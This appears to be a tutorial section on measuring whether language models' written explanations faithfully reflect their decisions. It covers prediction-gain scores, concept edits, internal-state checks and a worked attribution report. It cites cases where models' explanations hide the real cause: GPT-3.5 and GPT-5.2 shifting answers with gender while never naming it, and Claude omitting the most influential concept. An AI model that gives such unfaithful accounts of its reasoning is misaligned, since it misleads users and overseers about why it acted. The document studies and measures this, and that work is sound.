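In *Walk the Talk*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

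A direct query tests only the claim it was designed to check and gives little evidence about the rest of the explanation. Claims such as "the applicant seemed risky" may not predict anything specific enough to test. If the model's answers to the same question vary, the evaluator also has to repeat both the original question and the changed one.

### Predicting answers to changed inputs

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests the whole explanation instead of one claim. An observer who has seen a model's answer to one question predicts its answer to a similar one, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

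normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each changed question came from a real row of data that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18 tested, acted as observers. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

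Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. Across the ten models for which the paper lists a rate, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it swerved.

Only part of the gain is evidence of fidelity. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell less in the other four families. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that other models lack. But explanations from models with no access to the one being explained still produced about nine-tenths of the gain.

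Randomness in the model's answers also limits the score. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have a gain of 77.8%, while the measured gain was 35.6%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall for both models.

An evaluator could test the reference the same way, by showing observers its top features and their signs instead of the explanation. If the reference helps observers less than the explanation does, a low agreement score between the two is a poor reason to reject the explanation.

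### Testing concepts instead of words

Written explanations usually refer to ideas, such as a patient's age, and not to single tokens. Matton and colleagues use another language model to list the concepts in a question and to write versions in which one concept is changed or missing. They collect 50 answers to each version and measure how far the distribution of answers shifts. The fidelity score is the correlation between these shifts and how often the explanations mention each concept as a reason. The ranges below are 90% credible intervals:

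| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

With only 30 questions per task, the intervals are too wide to rank the models. The method is more useful for finding what an explanation leaves out. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect.

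This method keeps the text natural, but it changes one concept at a time, so it handles interactions as poorly as removing single features does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found that the method produced medically inconsistent questions about breast cancer. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by using concepts as the features of a Shapley reference. With five concepts, this would require 32 versions of the question, and someone should check each one for errors.

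Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroFaith* that after an edit, a model may base its new answer on some other part of the text. They examine the model's internal state instead. To name the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*, a model might first identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. If its explanation names Bergman, they check whether his name can be decoded from that internal state. Among correct answers, this check succeeded for 48% of explanations from the smallest Gemma 2 model and 69% from the largest. Unlike Shapley values and integrated gradients, the test can provide evidence about the process by which a model reaches its answer. But it requires access to the model's internals, and a model may represent a name internally without using it to reach the answer.

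### A worked report

The report below is for the explanation "x1 and x2 mattered most" of the running model's output:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | x1 and x2 contributed more than x3 to the difference between this output and the output for all zeros |
| Model and input | f = x1·x2² + 0.4·x3 at (1,1,1) |
| Features | x1, x2 and x3, with one score each |
| Payoff | The model's raw output |
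| Removal rule | Missing features take their baseline values |
| Baseline input | (0,0,0), with an output of 0 |
| Shapley reference | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Integrated-gradients reference | 0.333, 0.667, 0.4 |
| Error | None for Shapley values (all eight coalitions); total within 0.0001 of 1.4 for integrated gradients (50 midpoint steps) |
| Access | Black-box for Shapley values (eight calls); white-box for integrated gradients (50 backward passes) |
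| Top-2 overlap | 1.0 with Shapley values; 0.5 with integrated gradients |
| Expected from guessing | 0.67 with either reference |
| Ceiling | 1.0 with either reference alone; 0.75 for the average of both |
| Removal test with a different rule | With missing features at 0.5, keeping x1 and x2 leaves 1.2, the most of any pair |
| Direct queries | Output falls by 1.0 without x1, 1.0 without x2 and 0.4 without x3 |

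The explanation reaches the 0.75 ceiling, so no other pair of features could have a higher average overlap with the two references. The removal test and the queries also support the explanation. Its low score against integrated gradients comes from how that method divides credit for the product term between x1 and x2.
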